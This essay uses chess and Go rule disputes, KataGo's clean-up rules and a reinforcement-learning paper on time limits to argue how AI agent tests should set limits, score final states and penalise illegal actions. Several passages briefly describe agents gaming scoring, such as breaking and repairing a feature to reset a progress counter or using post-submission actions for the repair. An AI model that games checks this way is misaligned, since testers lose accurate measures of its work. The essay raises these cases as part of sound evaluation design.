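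Superko is still harder to play under than simple ko, because the legality of a move can depend on a board from much earlier in the game. A player can often avoid the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, since those two moves change the board and the recapture no longer repeats it. The human version of the attack therefore required Pelrine to leave KataGo few threats. Any agent playing under a ban on repetition needs access to the full history, and tests should include some positions where that history changes which move is right.

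### When the clock runs out

A player can run out of time in any position, even a winning one. Under FIDE rules, the opponent then wins if any series of legal moves, however foolish, could end with the opponent checkmating that player. Otherwise the game is a draw.

US Chess has a stricter rule for winning on time with few pieces left. If a player runs out of time and the opponent has only a king and one bishop or knight, the game is a draw unless the opponent can force a win. The same applies if the opponent has only a king and two knights and the player who ran out of time has no pawns.

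A forum post called *Insufficient material to win on time* gives a position where the two rules produce different results. White has a king on h8 and a pawn on h5, and Black has a king on f8 and a knight on f3. White is to move and can draw easily by moving the king out of the corner. If White's time runs out, the American rule gives a draw, because Black has only a knight and no forced win.

Under FIDE's rule Black wins, because legal moves could lead to checkmate in two moves by each side, even though White would have to cooperate. White could push the pawn to h6 and, after the knight went to e5, push it again to h7. The pawn would then block its own king's escape, and Black would give checkmate with the knight on g6.

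According to the post, the American rule is a reasonable compromise 99% of the time. It avoids giving a win to somebody with no realistic chance of one, but it is harder for the director, who may have to work out whether a win is forced. FIDE's test needs no judgement about good play, though it can still be difficult to apply in a blocked position. Under both rules, checkmate ends the game, so it doesn't matter if the player who gave it then runs out of time.

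### Cut-off runs in training

The same problem comes up in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. Researchers often stop a training run after a fixed number of steps and start again from a new position, so that the agent sees more varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes what goes wrong if the learning program treats such a stop as the end of the task.

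Many of these agents learn a value $V(s)$, an estimate of the total future reward from situation $s$. A reward that arrives later counts for less, because each extra step multiplies it by a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, training moves $V(s)$ towards a target:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has truly ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation} \end{cases}$$

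Suppose an agent balances a pole and earns 1 point per step until the pole falls, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. If it can balance the pole forever, the correct value satisfies $V = 1 + 0.99V$, which gives $V = 100$. When the pole falls, the agent can earn no more points, so the target for the last step is 1. When the researcher stops the run while the pole is still upright, the target should be $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. A program that treats this stop as a fall uses 1 in both cases, which teaches the agent that a balanced pole is as bad as a falling one.

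The damage depends on the length of the run. If all balanced positions look the same to the agent, and runs always last $T$ steps, one target in every $T$ is wrong. The value then settles where

$$V = 1 + 0.99\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)V .$$

That comes to about 34 with a limit of 50 steps, 67 with 200 steps and 91 with 1,000. The task and the agent's skill stay the same, but the learned value changes with a limit set only for convenience.

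Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on simulated robots. One of them, a hopping leg, trained in runs of 200 steps and then kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

Some limits are part of the task, and the first line of the formula then applies to the cut-off too. The agent also needs to be given the time remaining. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent can stay put for no reward or jump for 1 point, but after jumping it loses a point on every further step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. Without the time remaining, the agent does best never to jump. When the hopping leg had a fixed time in which to travel as far as possible, and was given the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. The resulting fall didn't lower its score because the run was ending, though it would have ruined a longer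 run.

As in the tablebase problem, once the rules contain a limit that affects the result, the time or moves remaining become part of the situation, and neither an agent nor a scorer can judge it correctly without knowing them.

The estimate $V(s')$ is suitable for training but would make a poor test score. It is the agent's own prediction of its result, and KataGo's prediction was badly wrong just before its early passes. The drawback of a fixed score, such as AlphaZero's automatic draw for overlong chess games, is that it ignores who was winning.

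### Limits for agents

Test designers usually limit an agent's steps, time, or tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Before choosing a number, they should decide whether the limit is part of the task. If a customer will wait only ten minutes, an agent that needs twelve has failed. If the limit exists only to keep the testing bill down, reaching it is only weak evidence that the agent couldn't have finished.

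Suppose an agent has 60 steps to repair a program. It makes a correct change at step 58 and is still checking its work when it reaches the limit.

| What the limit is for | Score at the limit |
|---|---|
| The user needs a submitted repair within 60 steps | Fail |
| The user will take whatever code exists after 60 steps | Pass, if the tests succeed |
| The tester wants to save money | "Cut off", to report separately or run again with more steps |

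If the limit belongs to the task, the agent should be able to see how much of it remains. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the agent guesses. The American chess rules are a partial exception. When a director counts moves for a player who is short of time, neither player has a right to know the count until it reaches fifty. But both players know the limit is fifty, and a careful player can keep count.

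A score also needs the limit printed beside it, because a different limit can reverse the result. *Positional adversarial training* reports that another of the adversaries, which uses the ring attack, beat the December 2023 network of the Go program KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, but in only 27% when it had 65,536. This limit applied to the thinking before each move rather than to the length of the game, so the size of the change doesn't carry over to language-model agents. But people who test those agents also have to choose a limit when they cap the tokens an agent may spend on reasoning, and results at two or three limits are much more informative than a result at one.

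Testers can sometimes get those results from a single run by setting a generous limit, saving the state after every step, and scoring the saved states at 50, 100 and 200 steps. This works only if the agent doesn't know its limit. An agent that expects 200 steps may spend the first 60 reading, when it would have started work sooner if it expected only 50.

The unit of the limit matters too. A step limit favours agents that put several commands into one step. A token limit counts long reasoning but not the hour a command might take to run. A time limit counts delays the agent didn't cause, such as those from a busy server. FIDE treats the chess clock as conclusive unless it has an evident defect, in which case the arbiter replaces it and works out the right times. A tester should likewise record outages and either restore the lost time or repeat the run.

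A separate limit on lack of progress can stop a hopeless run early without rushing one that is making progress. It needs an event that restarts the count, and the agent mustn't be able to trigger that event over and over. If the count restarted whenever a test passed, an agent could break and repair the same feature forever. It is better to restart it only when a test passes for the first time, because the number of tests is finite, like the number of pawn moves in a chess game.

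An agent may read code for a long time before any test passes, so the tester can set the limit at perhaps twice the longest stretch without progress in runs that eventually succeeded. Those runs have to come from trials with a generous limit, because a tight one would have cut off the slow successes. FIDE's doubled allowance of 1928 was based on a wrong estimate for the rook and bishop, so the tester should recheck the limit when the model or the tasks change.

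Bans on repetition are riskier for agents than for Go players. An agent that undoes a bad change returns the code to an earlier state, and an agent waiting for a long job may sensibly run the same status command ten times. A rule modelled on superko would forbid both. It is usually safer to let the agent repeat itself and have the progress limit end the run.

For the program-repair task, the instructions might say:

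> You have 60 actions, and each reply from the system shows how many are left. The run also stops after 25 actions in a row in which no test passes for the first time. In either case, a program will test the code as it stands, and that result counts. If you submit with your last action, the submission counts.

The last sentence covers an agent that finishes exactly at the limit. A harness that checks the limit before it processes the action would get this case wrong. FIDE's rules include the same kind of provision for a checkmate on the 75th move.

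## Choose how the final position is scored: agreement, a ruling, or playing it out

Once a game is over, somebody still has to turn the final position into a result. In Go, the players can agree which stones are dead, a referee can decide for them, or they can play on until they have captured every dead stone. The winner can depend on which method they use, even on a board of five lines by five:

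```
. B W . B
. B W . .
. B W W W
. B W . .
. B W . B
```

B is a black stone, W is a white stone and a dot is an empty point. Each player has placed seven stones and captured none. There is no komi. Suicide, a move that leaves the player's own stones without a liberty, is illegal. Black passes, then White passes.

### One board, several scores

Human players would see that the two black stones on the right can't escape, and would remove them. Under area scoring, which Chinese players use, Black then scores 10 for five stones and the five empty points in the first column. White scores 15 for seven stones and four points in each right-hand corner. The British Go Association's *In the Dark?* explains that a player needs more than half the board to win, here 13 of the 25 points, and that prisoners go back into the supply of unplayed stones.

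Under the unmodified Tromp-Taylor rules, the two corner stones stay on the board. Black gets 12 points, seven for stones and five for the first column. The three empty points in each right-hand corner touch both colours, so White gets only the seven points for its own stones and loses.

The modified version from KataGo's self-play restores the 15–10 result. White's stones form a single group, and Black can never completely fill either corner, because the last stone would be suicide. White therefore keeps a liberty in both corners even if it passes forever, which makes the group pass-alive. In each corner, only the point under the black stone doesn't touch White, and the definition of pass-alive territory allows one such point.

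This result depends on the ban on suicide. Without it, Black could fill one corner, lose those stones, and then fill it again except for the corner point. White would have liberties only in the other corner, and Black could fill those too.

By territory, White has eight points in the corners plus two prisoners, and Black has five points in the first column, so White wins 10–5. But suppose Black insists that the corner stones are alive, and White has to capture them to prove they are dead. Each stone has two liberties, so White needs four moves, and Black passes every time. White still gets the two prisoners but has filled in four points of its own territory, and now wins only 6–5. If White had been ahead by three points instead of five, it would have lost the game by capturing the stones.

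| How the board is scored | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Area, after the players agree to remove the corner stones | 15 | 10 |
| Area, exactly as the board stands | 7 | 12 |
| Area, after a program clears pass-alive territory | 15 | 10 |
| Area, after White captures the stones in four moves | 15 | 10 |
| Territory, after the players agree to remove the corner stones | 10 | 5 |
| Territory, after White captures the stones in four unanswered moves | 6 | 5 |

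Japanese players count territory, so they have more reason than Chinese players to settle things by agreement.

### How Japanese custom became written rules

Nobody codified the rules of Go in Japan during the Tokugawa period (1615–1868), although the standard of play rose greatly. Players relied on custom, which seems to have worked well enough until October 1928.

Segoe Kensaku, ranked 7 dan, was playing White against the 3-dan Takahashi Shigeyuki, who had a two-stone handicap. The right side of the board contained a thousand-year ko, a standoff that both players often leave alone because starting the ko fight is risky. Segoe was about 20 points ahead and suggested that the game was over. Bill Spight writes in *The Segoe-Takahashi 10,000 year ko rules crisis* that the weaker player would usually agree, but Takahashi stared at the ceiling. After they filled all the neutral points, it was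 Segoe's turn and he had no useful move left.

Accounts differ about what Segoe and Takahashi argued over. Ikeda, who wrote a long study of the rules, says in *Thousand-Year Ko* that Segoe passed and that Takahashi objected because moving was an obligation, not a right. Ikeda was a computer engineer at Fujitsu and a keen amateur player, according to the study's *Translator's Preface*. John Fairbairn, who has translated many Japanese writings on Go, relies on an account that the referee, Iwasa Kei, published in January 1929. Fairbairn finds no mention of passes or obligations in it. In his version, Segoe appealed to custom, and Takahashi had a gut feeling that this was illogical. Fairbairn's version is probably closer to the truth because it comes from a witness writing soon after the game. Spight also doubts that Takahashi would have argued with Segoe himself.

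An obligation to move would have changed the game far beyond this one dispute. Players with no useful moves left would have had to fill in their own territory, and Spight points out that a player who was behind on the count could sometimes have forced the opponent to resign.

Baron Okura, the Nihon Ki-in's patron, eventually settled the matter, but his decision gave future players no rule to follow. *Void games because of a multiple ko or eternal life*, a list of unusual professional results, records the decision as "White wins (but Black does not lose)". Fairbairn calls it an administrative ruling by a man tired of squabbling players. Spight suspects that Okura also wanted to avoid offending players from western Japan, because the game was part of a match between East and West.

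The next major dispute came in July 1948, when Iwamoto Kaoru and Go Seigen began a ten-game match. Iwamoto, playing Black, left the last ko on the board unfilled. Filling it would have lost him a point, and he argued that he didn't need to because he had more ko threats. A ko threat is a move elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, after which the player may recapture the ko.

Segoe was now the referee, and he couldn't resolve the question. The Yomiuri newspaper, which sponsored the match, published the result as "White won by 1 or 2 points", according to GoBase's *Go Seigen Best of Ten Matches*. Several days later, somebody found a byelaw that a Nihon Ki-in committee had written years earlier. It supported Iwamoto, so the margin became one point. The following year, the Nihon Ki-in's first full code required players to reinforce positions like this. Ikeda notes in *Connecting a Final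 Ko* that Go Seigen would have won by two points under that rule.

In *Major Defects in the Japanese Rules*, Ikeda complains that the 1949 code, which mostly recorded existing customs, mixed the principles of the game with rules of conduct and expressed both imprecisely. The code gave players no clear way to signal that they wanted to end the game, a gap that still caused trouble in the 2002 Kisei match. Ikeda's most serious complaint is that some of the rules had no logical explanation.

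Fairbairn (2013), in *1001 GoGoD Games for your Coffee Break #62*, judges the code's authors less harshly. He says they never intended mathematical rigour and tried to partly accommodate each of several conflicting opinions. Their committee studied a 1941 game in which Ito Kiyoko declared play over at move 250 and her opponent, Takeda, disagreed. Ito passed anyway, lost eight points in the exchange that followed, and still won. A compromise may have been the only code that professionals with such different habits would accept, but it gave referees little basis for deciding new cases.

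Such a case arose in January 1959, when Go Seigen played Takagawa Shukaku. Go, playing White, had a weak point where Takagawa could force a ko. The referee ruled under the 1949 code that Go had to add a protective stone, so Takagawa won by half a point. Go thought the stone was unnecessary because Takagawa had no ko threats.

An appendix to Go's *Go on Go* continues the game with moves that Go and Takagawa never played. Go starts the ko, the players use up the neutral points, and Go passes. He then switches to a smaller ko for which his remaining threats are large enough. In the end, Takagawa can only pass or fill in his own territory, and Go wins by half a point.

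Even this continuation depends on an extra rule. If a pass counted as a ko threat, Takagawa could pass and then retake the ko as often as he liked, so the appendix assumes that a pass doesn't count. Ikeda agrees, because otherwise the same position would keep recurring, but he notes that the 1949 code didn't fully settle the point. Players who play out a disputed position therefore still need to know exactly which rules apply.

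Iwamoto and Go had both relied on having more ko threats. According to Ikeda's *Reinforcement Questions (1)*, the leading player Honinbo Shusai had argued around 1930 that a player with more threats didn't need to reinforce. The Nihon Ki-in used this as its working rule, but after the disputes in Go Seigen's two games it required reinforcement regardless of threats. Ikeda gives one position that is a draw under this requirement. Consistent with Shusai's view, Black wins by two points if the players continue under either of two sets of rules that Ikeda proposes.

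The official rule is still easier to apply, because nobody has to count ko threats. But a player may have to give up a point to defend against an attack that would have failed.

In 1962 the Nihon Ki-in appointed a rules reform committee that included professionals and rules theorists, as Ikeda's *Efforts at Formulating the Japanese Rules* recounts. A general meeting rejected the committee's first proposal, and the organisation never acted on the later ones. The present rules, largely the work of the 9-dan professional Sakai Takeshi, came into force only in 1989.

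Sakai replaced many of the old special rulings with a general ko rule that applies only after the game has stopped, while the players work out which stones are alive. A player who loses a stone in a ko can't recapture until they have passed once for that particular ko. Threats elsewhere no longer help, so the stones in each part of the board have to survive on their own. This is why a player in Iwamoto's position must add a stone before the game stops.

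The Nihon Ki-in's *Japanese Rules of Go* (1989) still depends on the players' good sense and mutual trust. Under Article 13, both players can lose the same game. Suppose they notice after two passes that whoever plays first at a certain point would win. Either may ask to resume, but the opponent of the player who asks gets to move first, so neither does. If they also can't agree that the game has ended, both lose. One commentator in an annotated edition of the rules calls this a "Rule Nobody Wants to Apply" and recommends ignoring it. A referee can do that, but a program will apply the rule unless the programmer leaves it out.

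### Bent four in the corner

Bent four in the corner is the best-known of the old special rulings. White has a group in the corner with no outside help and three black stones inside it. If Black adds a fourth stone, White can capture all four, leaving the four empty points bent around the corner that give the position its name. Black then plays back into that space and starts a ko in which Black makes the first capture. White can't make the group safe by moving first.

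The usual argument is that Black can choose when to begin, so Black can first remove all of White's ko threats elsewhere on the board and then win the ko. Under territory scoring, Black would lose points by removing the threats, so Japanese players skipped the procedure and treated White's group as dead.

Ikeda calls this justification "extremely imperfect". In *Basic Problems of Territory Rules (Examples)*, he shows a board with a ko threat that the attacker can't remove. The defender can use that threat to win the ko if the players fight it out, but the defender's group is still dead under the traditional ruling. Ikeda concludes that new rules would have to drop the ruling.

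The 1989 code keeps this ruling but derives it from the general rule about ko. Black makes the first capture in the ko, and White has to pass before recapturing. Black uses the extra turn to capture the whole group. An unremovable threat doesn't help White, because Black's answer to it doesn't lift the ban on recapturing.

One of the code's examples adds a thousand-year ko elsewhere on the board. White makes a threat there, but Black captures that ko too, so White needs a separate pass for each ko before retaking it. Black finishes whichever ko White passes for first, before White can retake it, and finishes the other after White's next pass.

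Ikeda's criticism therefore fits the first code much better than the second. Still, the newer rule is mainly a tidy way to reach the traditional rulings. During a game, threats elsewhere on the board decide kos, so someone who doubts the traditional ruling has no reason to accept a rule that excludes those threats.

Programmers can also code the custom directly for a limited set of positions. *A library of eyes in Go, I* (Wolf, 2009) gives a procedure for calculating how many outside ko threats a player needs to win a corner fight. It classifies bent-four positions as unconditionally dead, in line with common practice. Wolf needed the definition to build a library of eyes, the enclosed spaces that keep groups alive. The library covers only eyes enclosed by a single connected group.

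### When players ask for a ruling

Most players have never read the Japanese 1989 rules. The forum user tiger314 (2017), in *Life and death dispute under Japanese 1989 rules*, describes how referees at small European tournaments settle disputes over whether a group is alive. Some resume the game and make each player hand over a prisoner for every pass. Others let the players try the position on a second board. Both methods can give the wrong answer under the Japanese rules because the referees leave out the special rule about ko.

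Spight replies that the code contains a procedure for deciding which stones are alive but doesn't mention a referee. Drawing on his training as a bridge director, he recommends that the referee have a book of official examples, and a strong player to consult if the position is too hard. He also recommends that the players fill the neutral points before the referee rules, because filling them can change which stones are alive, and because doing so first reduces the risk that a player learns something useful from the ruling and then resumes the game.

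In the same discussion, Fairbairn argues against writing down too much. He recalls a strong amateur in Japan who was annoyed at having to play a weak opponent without a handicap, and passed in reply to the first move. The opponent also passed, ending the game with one stone on the board. The Nihon Ki-in decided that the strong player had lost, and Fairbairn counts this as a victory for common sense over rules. But tiger314 points out that the rules give the same result, because the only stone on the board was alive and surrounded everything else.

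Fairbairn is probably right that disputes are rare enough for an amateur tournament to tolerate an imperfect referee. But an automatic test may involve thousands of runs, and then even a rare type of dispute will recur. If the referee rules differently each time, the scores become harder to compare.

### Playing on without losing points

Under area scoring, players can settle a dispute without a referee by playing on. *Scoring in wéiqí* explains that they can always do this without losing points. On the five-by-five board, White's four capturing moves turn four empty points into four stones, so White's score remains 15.

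The old Chinese rules made this even simpler, because nobody had to define territory. A player got a point for every stone on the board and every stone that could still be added while leaving each group the two empty points it needs to stay alive. That gives White 13 points and Black 8, the same margin as before.

The modern Chinese rules still require some judgement. The organisers of the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs, found the rules slightly ambiguous and too reliant on imprecise instructions to the referee, especially about repeated positions. Entrants were unsure how the referee would interpret the rules, so the organisers wrote their own version.

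American players can count territory and still settle disputes by playing on, because a player who passes gives the opponent a stone, which counts as a prisoner. Spight suggested this in a 1977 article for the American Go Association's journal, and the AGA (1991) adopted it in its rules.

Pass stones work because the two counts give the same margin whenever both players have used the same number of stones. The American Go Association shows this with a little algebra. Let $A$ be a player's stones left on the board at the end, $P$ the player's stones that the opponent has captured and $T$ the player's territory, with $b$ and $w$ for Black and White. If both have used the same number of stones and no neutral points remain, then

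$$A_b + P_b = A_w + P_w .$$

Moving the terms around and adding the difference in territory gives

$$(A_b + T_b) - (A_w + T_w) = (T_b - P_b) - (T_w - P_w).$$

The left side is Black's lead by area, and the right side is Black's lead by territory. After the players remove the two corner stones from the five-by-five board, the area count is $10 - 15 = -5$. The territory count is $(5 - 2) - (8 - 0) = -5$, so White wins by five either way.

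If White then makes four capturing moves while Black passes, White has used four more stones than Black and the equation no longer holds. Black's four pass stones restore it by counting as prisoners, which brings White's score from 6 back up to 10. The two passes that end the game cancel out.

White also has to make the last move, with an extra pass if necessary, so that both players have used the same number of stones. The American Go E-Journal explains that with the usual komi of 7.5, the stone White hands over for this pass can reduce a winning margin but can't change the winner.

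If the players can't agree which stones are dead, they resume the game, and the opponent of the last player to pass moves first. The U.S. Go Congress' *Rules and Guidelines* points out that this lets players resolve any unclear position without a referee, but they still have to capture the dead stones. If both pass again instead, American Go Association rules leave every stone on the board, and White would lose the five-by-five game. KataGo similarly lost to the pass attack because it passed while it still needed to capture.

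The American method produces totals that look Japanese, but the margin follows area scoring. That margin can differ by a point from the Japanese one when Black makes the last move of the game proper.

### KataGo's two clean-up phases

Ikeda had already found a way to keep territory scoring without making players lose points to prove that stones are dead. Under his proposed rules, two passes end the game only provisionally. The players then continue and capture all removable stones. Each must use the same number of stones, so a move inside one's own territory loses no more points than a pass. In an example from *Bent Four in the Corner*, the players settle a bent four this way, and the result agrees with the traditional ruling.

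KataGo's developers do something similar for games under territory scoring. After the first two passes, play continues through two clean-up phases. The players take turns as before, and each phase ends after two more passes.

In the first phase, only the ko rules change. They follow the 1989 code, so a player can't recapture a ko until they have spent a turn lifting the ban on it. A bent four therefore dies even if the defender has an unremovable ko threat elsewhere.

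In the second phase, each move also earns the player one point, which makes up for the territory it fills. On the five-by-five board, White makes its four captures and gets four points for them, so the result is again 10–5. Black can't gain by playing more hopeless stones, because each one earns Black a point but also gives White a prisoner.

The developers split the clean-up because a single phase would encourage an odd contest over who passes first. Suppose a White group survives the main game only because White has enough ko threats. Once the ko rules change, the group needs a protective stone. If the point per move began at the same time, White could add that stone for free by moving first in the clean-up. But if Black moved first, Black would attack the group, so White would have to protect it during the main game and lose a point.

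The player who passes first in the main game also moves first in the clean-up. Both players would therefore have a reason to waste ko threats, hoping to make the other pass second, which doesn't happen in real Japanese games. With two phases, the players settle any groups that the new ko rules have weakened before they begin to earn points for moving, so White loses a point for the protective stone no matter when White plays it.

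KataGo's version still differs from the Japanese rules in one known case, a corner shape called three points without capturing. Traditionally, one player received three points there without capturing anything, and KataGo's clean-up usually gives the same result. Under the 1989 code, however, the position is a seki and is worth nothing if the players leave it alone. To get any points, the player has to play it out before the game ends, and may get only two.

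KataGo's rules also differ from the Japanese code in a few more exotic positions, though its documentation doesn't list them all. Some repeated positions end in "no result" automatically under KataGo's rules, whereas the Japanese code requires the players to agree. The developers expect the results to match closely only if both players try to maximise their scores during the clean-up. An opponent that stops trying to do so after the first two passes could leave its own dead stones alone but also fail to capture the other player's.

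The clean-up also takes time. The developers admit that an attacker can pointlessly prolong the game in one kind of seki involving two kos, and they ask in a footnote for a better rule. Even so, two programs can finish a game under nearly Japanese rules without a referee, which they couldn't do under the Nihon Ki-in's own text.

### Scoring an agent's final state

AI agents can leave behind the equivalent of dead stones. Suppose an agent repairs a program correctly but also leaves notes, a debugging script and a copy of the old code. A colleague would ignore or delete these files, but a scorer that accepts changes only to certain files would mark the repair as failed.

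One solution is to let a judge, either a person or a language model, decide which files matter. A judge can handle leftover files that the tester didn't foresee. But each ruling costs money, and two judges may disagree about the same file. A language model may also accept the agent's description of a file without opening it, much as the judges in Advani's experiment seem to have accepted confident closing messages. It helps to give the judge a set of decided examples, as with Spight's referee, and the judge should see the actual files.

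The tester can instead approximate the custom with a program. Before scoring, it might delete everything in the temporary folder and any file whose name ends in ".tmp". This is easy to run and always gives the same answer, but it would miss a debugging script that the agent saved beside the main code. A broader rule, such as deleting every new file, would catch the script but could also remove a file that the repaired code needs. KataGo's pass-alive clause removes only stones that are certain to be dead. A file rule this narrow will leave some harmless clutter in place, so the tester should check a sample of the failures it causes.

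The third option is to require the agent to delete its own leftovers before it submits, which makes the custom unnecessary. The scorer then judges the folder as it stands. This is the clearest rule, but it fails a good repair if the agent forgets one file. Deleting files also uses up actions, so an agent that finishes the repair at action 58 of 60 can't delete three files one at a time.

A tester can remove that last drawback as KataGo's developers did, by compensating for the clean-up. For example, the harness might give the agent ten extra actions after it submits. If the agent could still edit the program then, it would have a reason to submit early and use the extra actions for part of the repair, just as a Go player would delay a protective move until the phase that compensates for it. The harness should therefore lock the repaired code when the agent submits, and let it use the extra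 actions only to delete files that it created.

The best choice depends partly on what the score is for. If users will review every repair, clutter hardly matters, and a cautious automatic rule with a judge for the remaining cases is probably good enough. If the repaired program goes straight into use, a stray file could do harm, so it is reasonable to require the agent to clean up and fail it if it doesn't. A benchmark that compares many agents also benefits from an explicit clean-up requirement, because every agent faces the same rule and nobody has to guess how a judge would rule.

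The prompt has to describe whichever scoring method the tester chooses. Otherwise, the agent may leave notes that a strict scorer will count against it, or waste half its actions deleting notes that a reviewer would ignore.

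## Decide what an illegal or malformed action costs

An agent can break a rule long before there is a final result to score. A model playing chess may try to move a piece it has already lost, and an agent repairing a program may send a command the harness can't read. The harness can reject the action and prompt the agent again, substitute a safe default, deduct points, or end the run as a loss.

The penalty for an illegal or malformed action changes what the final score measures. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are illegal or malformed and a run takes 40 actions. If the first error ends the run, the agent loses 87% of its runs this way, so the score mostly measures reliability. If a run ends only after four failed attempts in a row, and attempts are independent, the agent loses about one run in 4,000 this way, so the score mostly measures how good its legal actions are. Real attempts aren't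 independent, because a model that has lost track of a piece's position will probably repeat the error.

Deducting points for an illegal or malformed action combines reliability and skill into one score, and the tester chooses how to weight them. If a default action replaces the invalid one instead, the effect of an error depends on how bad the default is at that moment.

### A Go title decided by where the stones were

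In January 2025, Ke Jie of China and Byun Sang-il of South Korea played the best-of-three final of the LG Cup, an international Go tournament held under Korean rules. Ke won the first game by 2.5 points, according to *29th LG Cup World Baduk Championship final controversy*. He lost the other two by forfeit, both after penalties for where he had put the stones he had captured.

The Korea Baduk Association (*baduk* is Korean for Go) introduced a rule on 8 November 2024 that required players to keep captured stones on the lid of their bowl. According to Global Times, each violation brought a warning and a two-point penalty, and a player who received two warnings lost the game.

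Korean players count territory, as Global Times' *‘Rule violation’ leads to loss for Chinese Go player Ke Jie* points out, so they need to see how many stones the opponent has taken. The rule makes sense for them, but Chinese players count area and have little reason to care where the captured stones go.

A forum thread called *LG Cup 29 final fiasco* contains arguments for and against the rule. Anyone with a record of the moves can score the game without the prisoners. But players also need a running count while they choose moves, and someone who has relied on the prisoners in the opponent's lid for thousands of games can't easily switch to remembering every capture.

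In the second game, Ke failed to put a captured stone on the lid at move 18, but the referee didn't penalise him until move 44. The Chinese side objected that the rules didn't specify when a player had to place the stone, and that the two-point penalty was too harsh. At move 80 Ke made the same mistake, and Byun alerted the referee. A spectator's account, *LG cup final game 2 forfeit by Ke Jie*, describes a conference of more than 20 minutes, then a wait of about half an hour, before the referee awarded Byun the game.

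Ke received another warning and two-point penalty in the third game, on 23 January. He forfeited in protest, which gave Byun the title (Asia Business Daily, *Defeat Brought by Repeating the Same Mistake*). One participant in *LG Cup 29 final fiasco* notes that this time Ke had put the stones back himself.

By then the argument was mainly about when the referee had stepped in. "You can't pause the game while he's still thinking," Ke protested. The Chinese Weiqi Association (*weiqi* is the Chinese name for Go) rejected the result, saying the intervention had come at the wrong time and disrupted the game. A pause can help the player whose turn it is by giving them extra time to think.

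Meng Tailing, a former Chinese champion, told Global Times that the rule was introduced after the tournament began and that nobody applied it until the final. On 28 January the Korea Baduk Association apologised to fans. China Daily (2025) reports that the association had announced the rule in advance but accepted that Chinese players might not have had enough time to adapt.

Ke bears some of the blame, because after move 44 he knew that the referee would enforce the rule. The size of the penalty is harder to defend, because the misplaced stones changed nothing on the board, while two points would have reduced his win in the first game to half a point. The match became a test of how quickly Ke could drop a habit that had been harmless under the rules he grew up with.

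A harness counts captures itself, so it doesn't need this rule. But many harnesses have similar rules, such as requiring the answer on the last line. If other software has to read that line, the requirement has a purpose, as the lid does for Korean players. If it is only for the tester's convenience, the harness should accept any answer it can read with certainty. A program can also avoid the dispute over timing by checking each action before accepting it, instead of 26 moves later.

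### An upside-down rook

A chess pawn that reaches the far end of the board turns into another piece, nearly always a queen. In fast games, players who can't find a spare queen often use a captured rook turned upside down. A chess blog, *the curse of upside down rook* (2017), calls this "the old blitz standby".

The custom decided the 2017 Canadian championship. Nikolay Noritsyn and Bator Sambuev had tied for first place and were still level after five playoff games. In the sixth, each player had five minutes plus three seconds a move. Noritsyn had six seconds left when he promoted a pawn. He looked for a black queen, saw none, put an upside-down rook on the square, said "queen" and pressed his clock (Klein, 2017, *Controversial Finish To Canadian Championship*).

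The chief arbiter, Pierre Dénommée, stopped the game and ruled that the piece was a rook. Sambuev then promoted his own pawn to a queen and won. Dénommée and another arbiter pointed to a black queen on the table, but the video showed that Sambuev had held it in his left hand for more than three minutes and put it down only after Noritsyn's move. Sambuev said he hadn't known he was holding it.

Noritsyn appealed, and the national appeals committee voted three to one against him. *Text of NAC Ruling* contains its members' opinions and Dénommée's report. Dénommée relied on the international arbiters' manual, under which an inverted rook is a rook whatever the player calls it. Noritsyn should have stopped the clock and asked for a queen, which the Laws allow. According to Dénommée, Noritsyn wrongly believed that stopping the clock would lose him the game.

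Lyle Craver, one of the members who voted against the appeal, wrote that the ruling is "contrary to what most players think they 'know'" and criticised the arbiter for not having spare queens ready. The dissenting member, Ilia Bluvshtein, wanted to annul the result and possibly replay the tiebreak, because Sambuev and the arbiter had also been at fault.

The ruling followed the manual, but the penalties make little sense side by side. The manual treats an inverted rook as a legal move, so Noritsyn couldn't take it back. Under the current Laws, a player who leaves the pawn on the last rank and presses the clock has made an illegal move, and the arbiter replaces the pawn with a queen and gives the opponent extra time. Noritsyn would therefore have done better to leave the pawn unpromoted.

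Software can make the same mistake by interpreting a faulty action instead of rejecting it. If a model promotes a pawn without naming the new piece, the harness can ask again or assume a queen. If the harness silently picks a rook, the model can lose the game because of a missing letter, and the log will show only a strange but legal move.

### What an illegal move costs in chess today

Under FIDE's Laws, a move counts as illegal only once the player has pressed the clock. The arbiter then restores the earlier position and gives the opponent two extra minutes, or one in rapid and blitz games. A second illegal move by the same player normally loses the game. The same penalties apply to pressing the clock without moving or after moving with two hands.

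The player must still move the piece they touched, so someone who answers a check with an illegal knight move may have to play another move with that knight, even a terrible one.

In rapid and blitz events without an arbiter for every game, an illegal move stands if neither the arbiter nor the opponent objects before the opponent's next move. That is reasonable when one arbiter is watching many fast games, but a harness checks every move, so there is no reason to let an illegal one stand.

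FIDE has changed how severely it penalizes illegal moves. Chess Tournament Services' *New FIDE Illegal Move Laws (July 1, 2017)* says that under the Laws of that month, a single illegal move lost a rapid or blitz game played without close supervision. Six months later, FIDE made the rule the same for standard, rapid and blitz chess, according to the Welsh Chess Union. More changes may follow. In August 2026 the FIDE Council sent a draft of new Laws to a working group (FIDE, 2026), but the decisions published by 24 November don't include adopting it (FIDE, 2026).

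### Three games with three penalties

Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle built Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's first three games, each of which handles illegal actions differently. The tests used models available in February 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken.

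In chess, the model is given the position and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If its move is illegal or unreadable, the harness returns only a message that the move wasn't legal and a request for another. The model gets three retries, and a fourth failure on the same turn loses the game. The harness accepts moves with small notation errors, such as a missing check symbol.

A list of legal moves would have made the test easier to run but removed much of what it measures, because a model that no longer tracks the board correctly could still pick a sensible-looking move from the list. The test also withholds the reason a move is illegal, since a message such as "your king is still in check" would reveal what the model had missed.

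Each pair of models played 40 games. In the ratings below, the weakest model is set at zero. A retry can follow either an illegal move or a formatting error.

| Model | Chess rating | Retries per game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | Under 0.2 |
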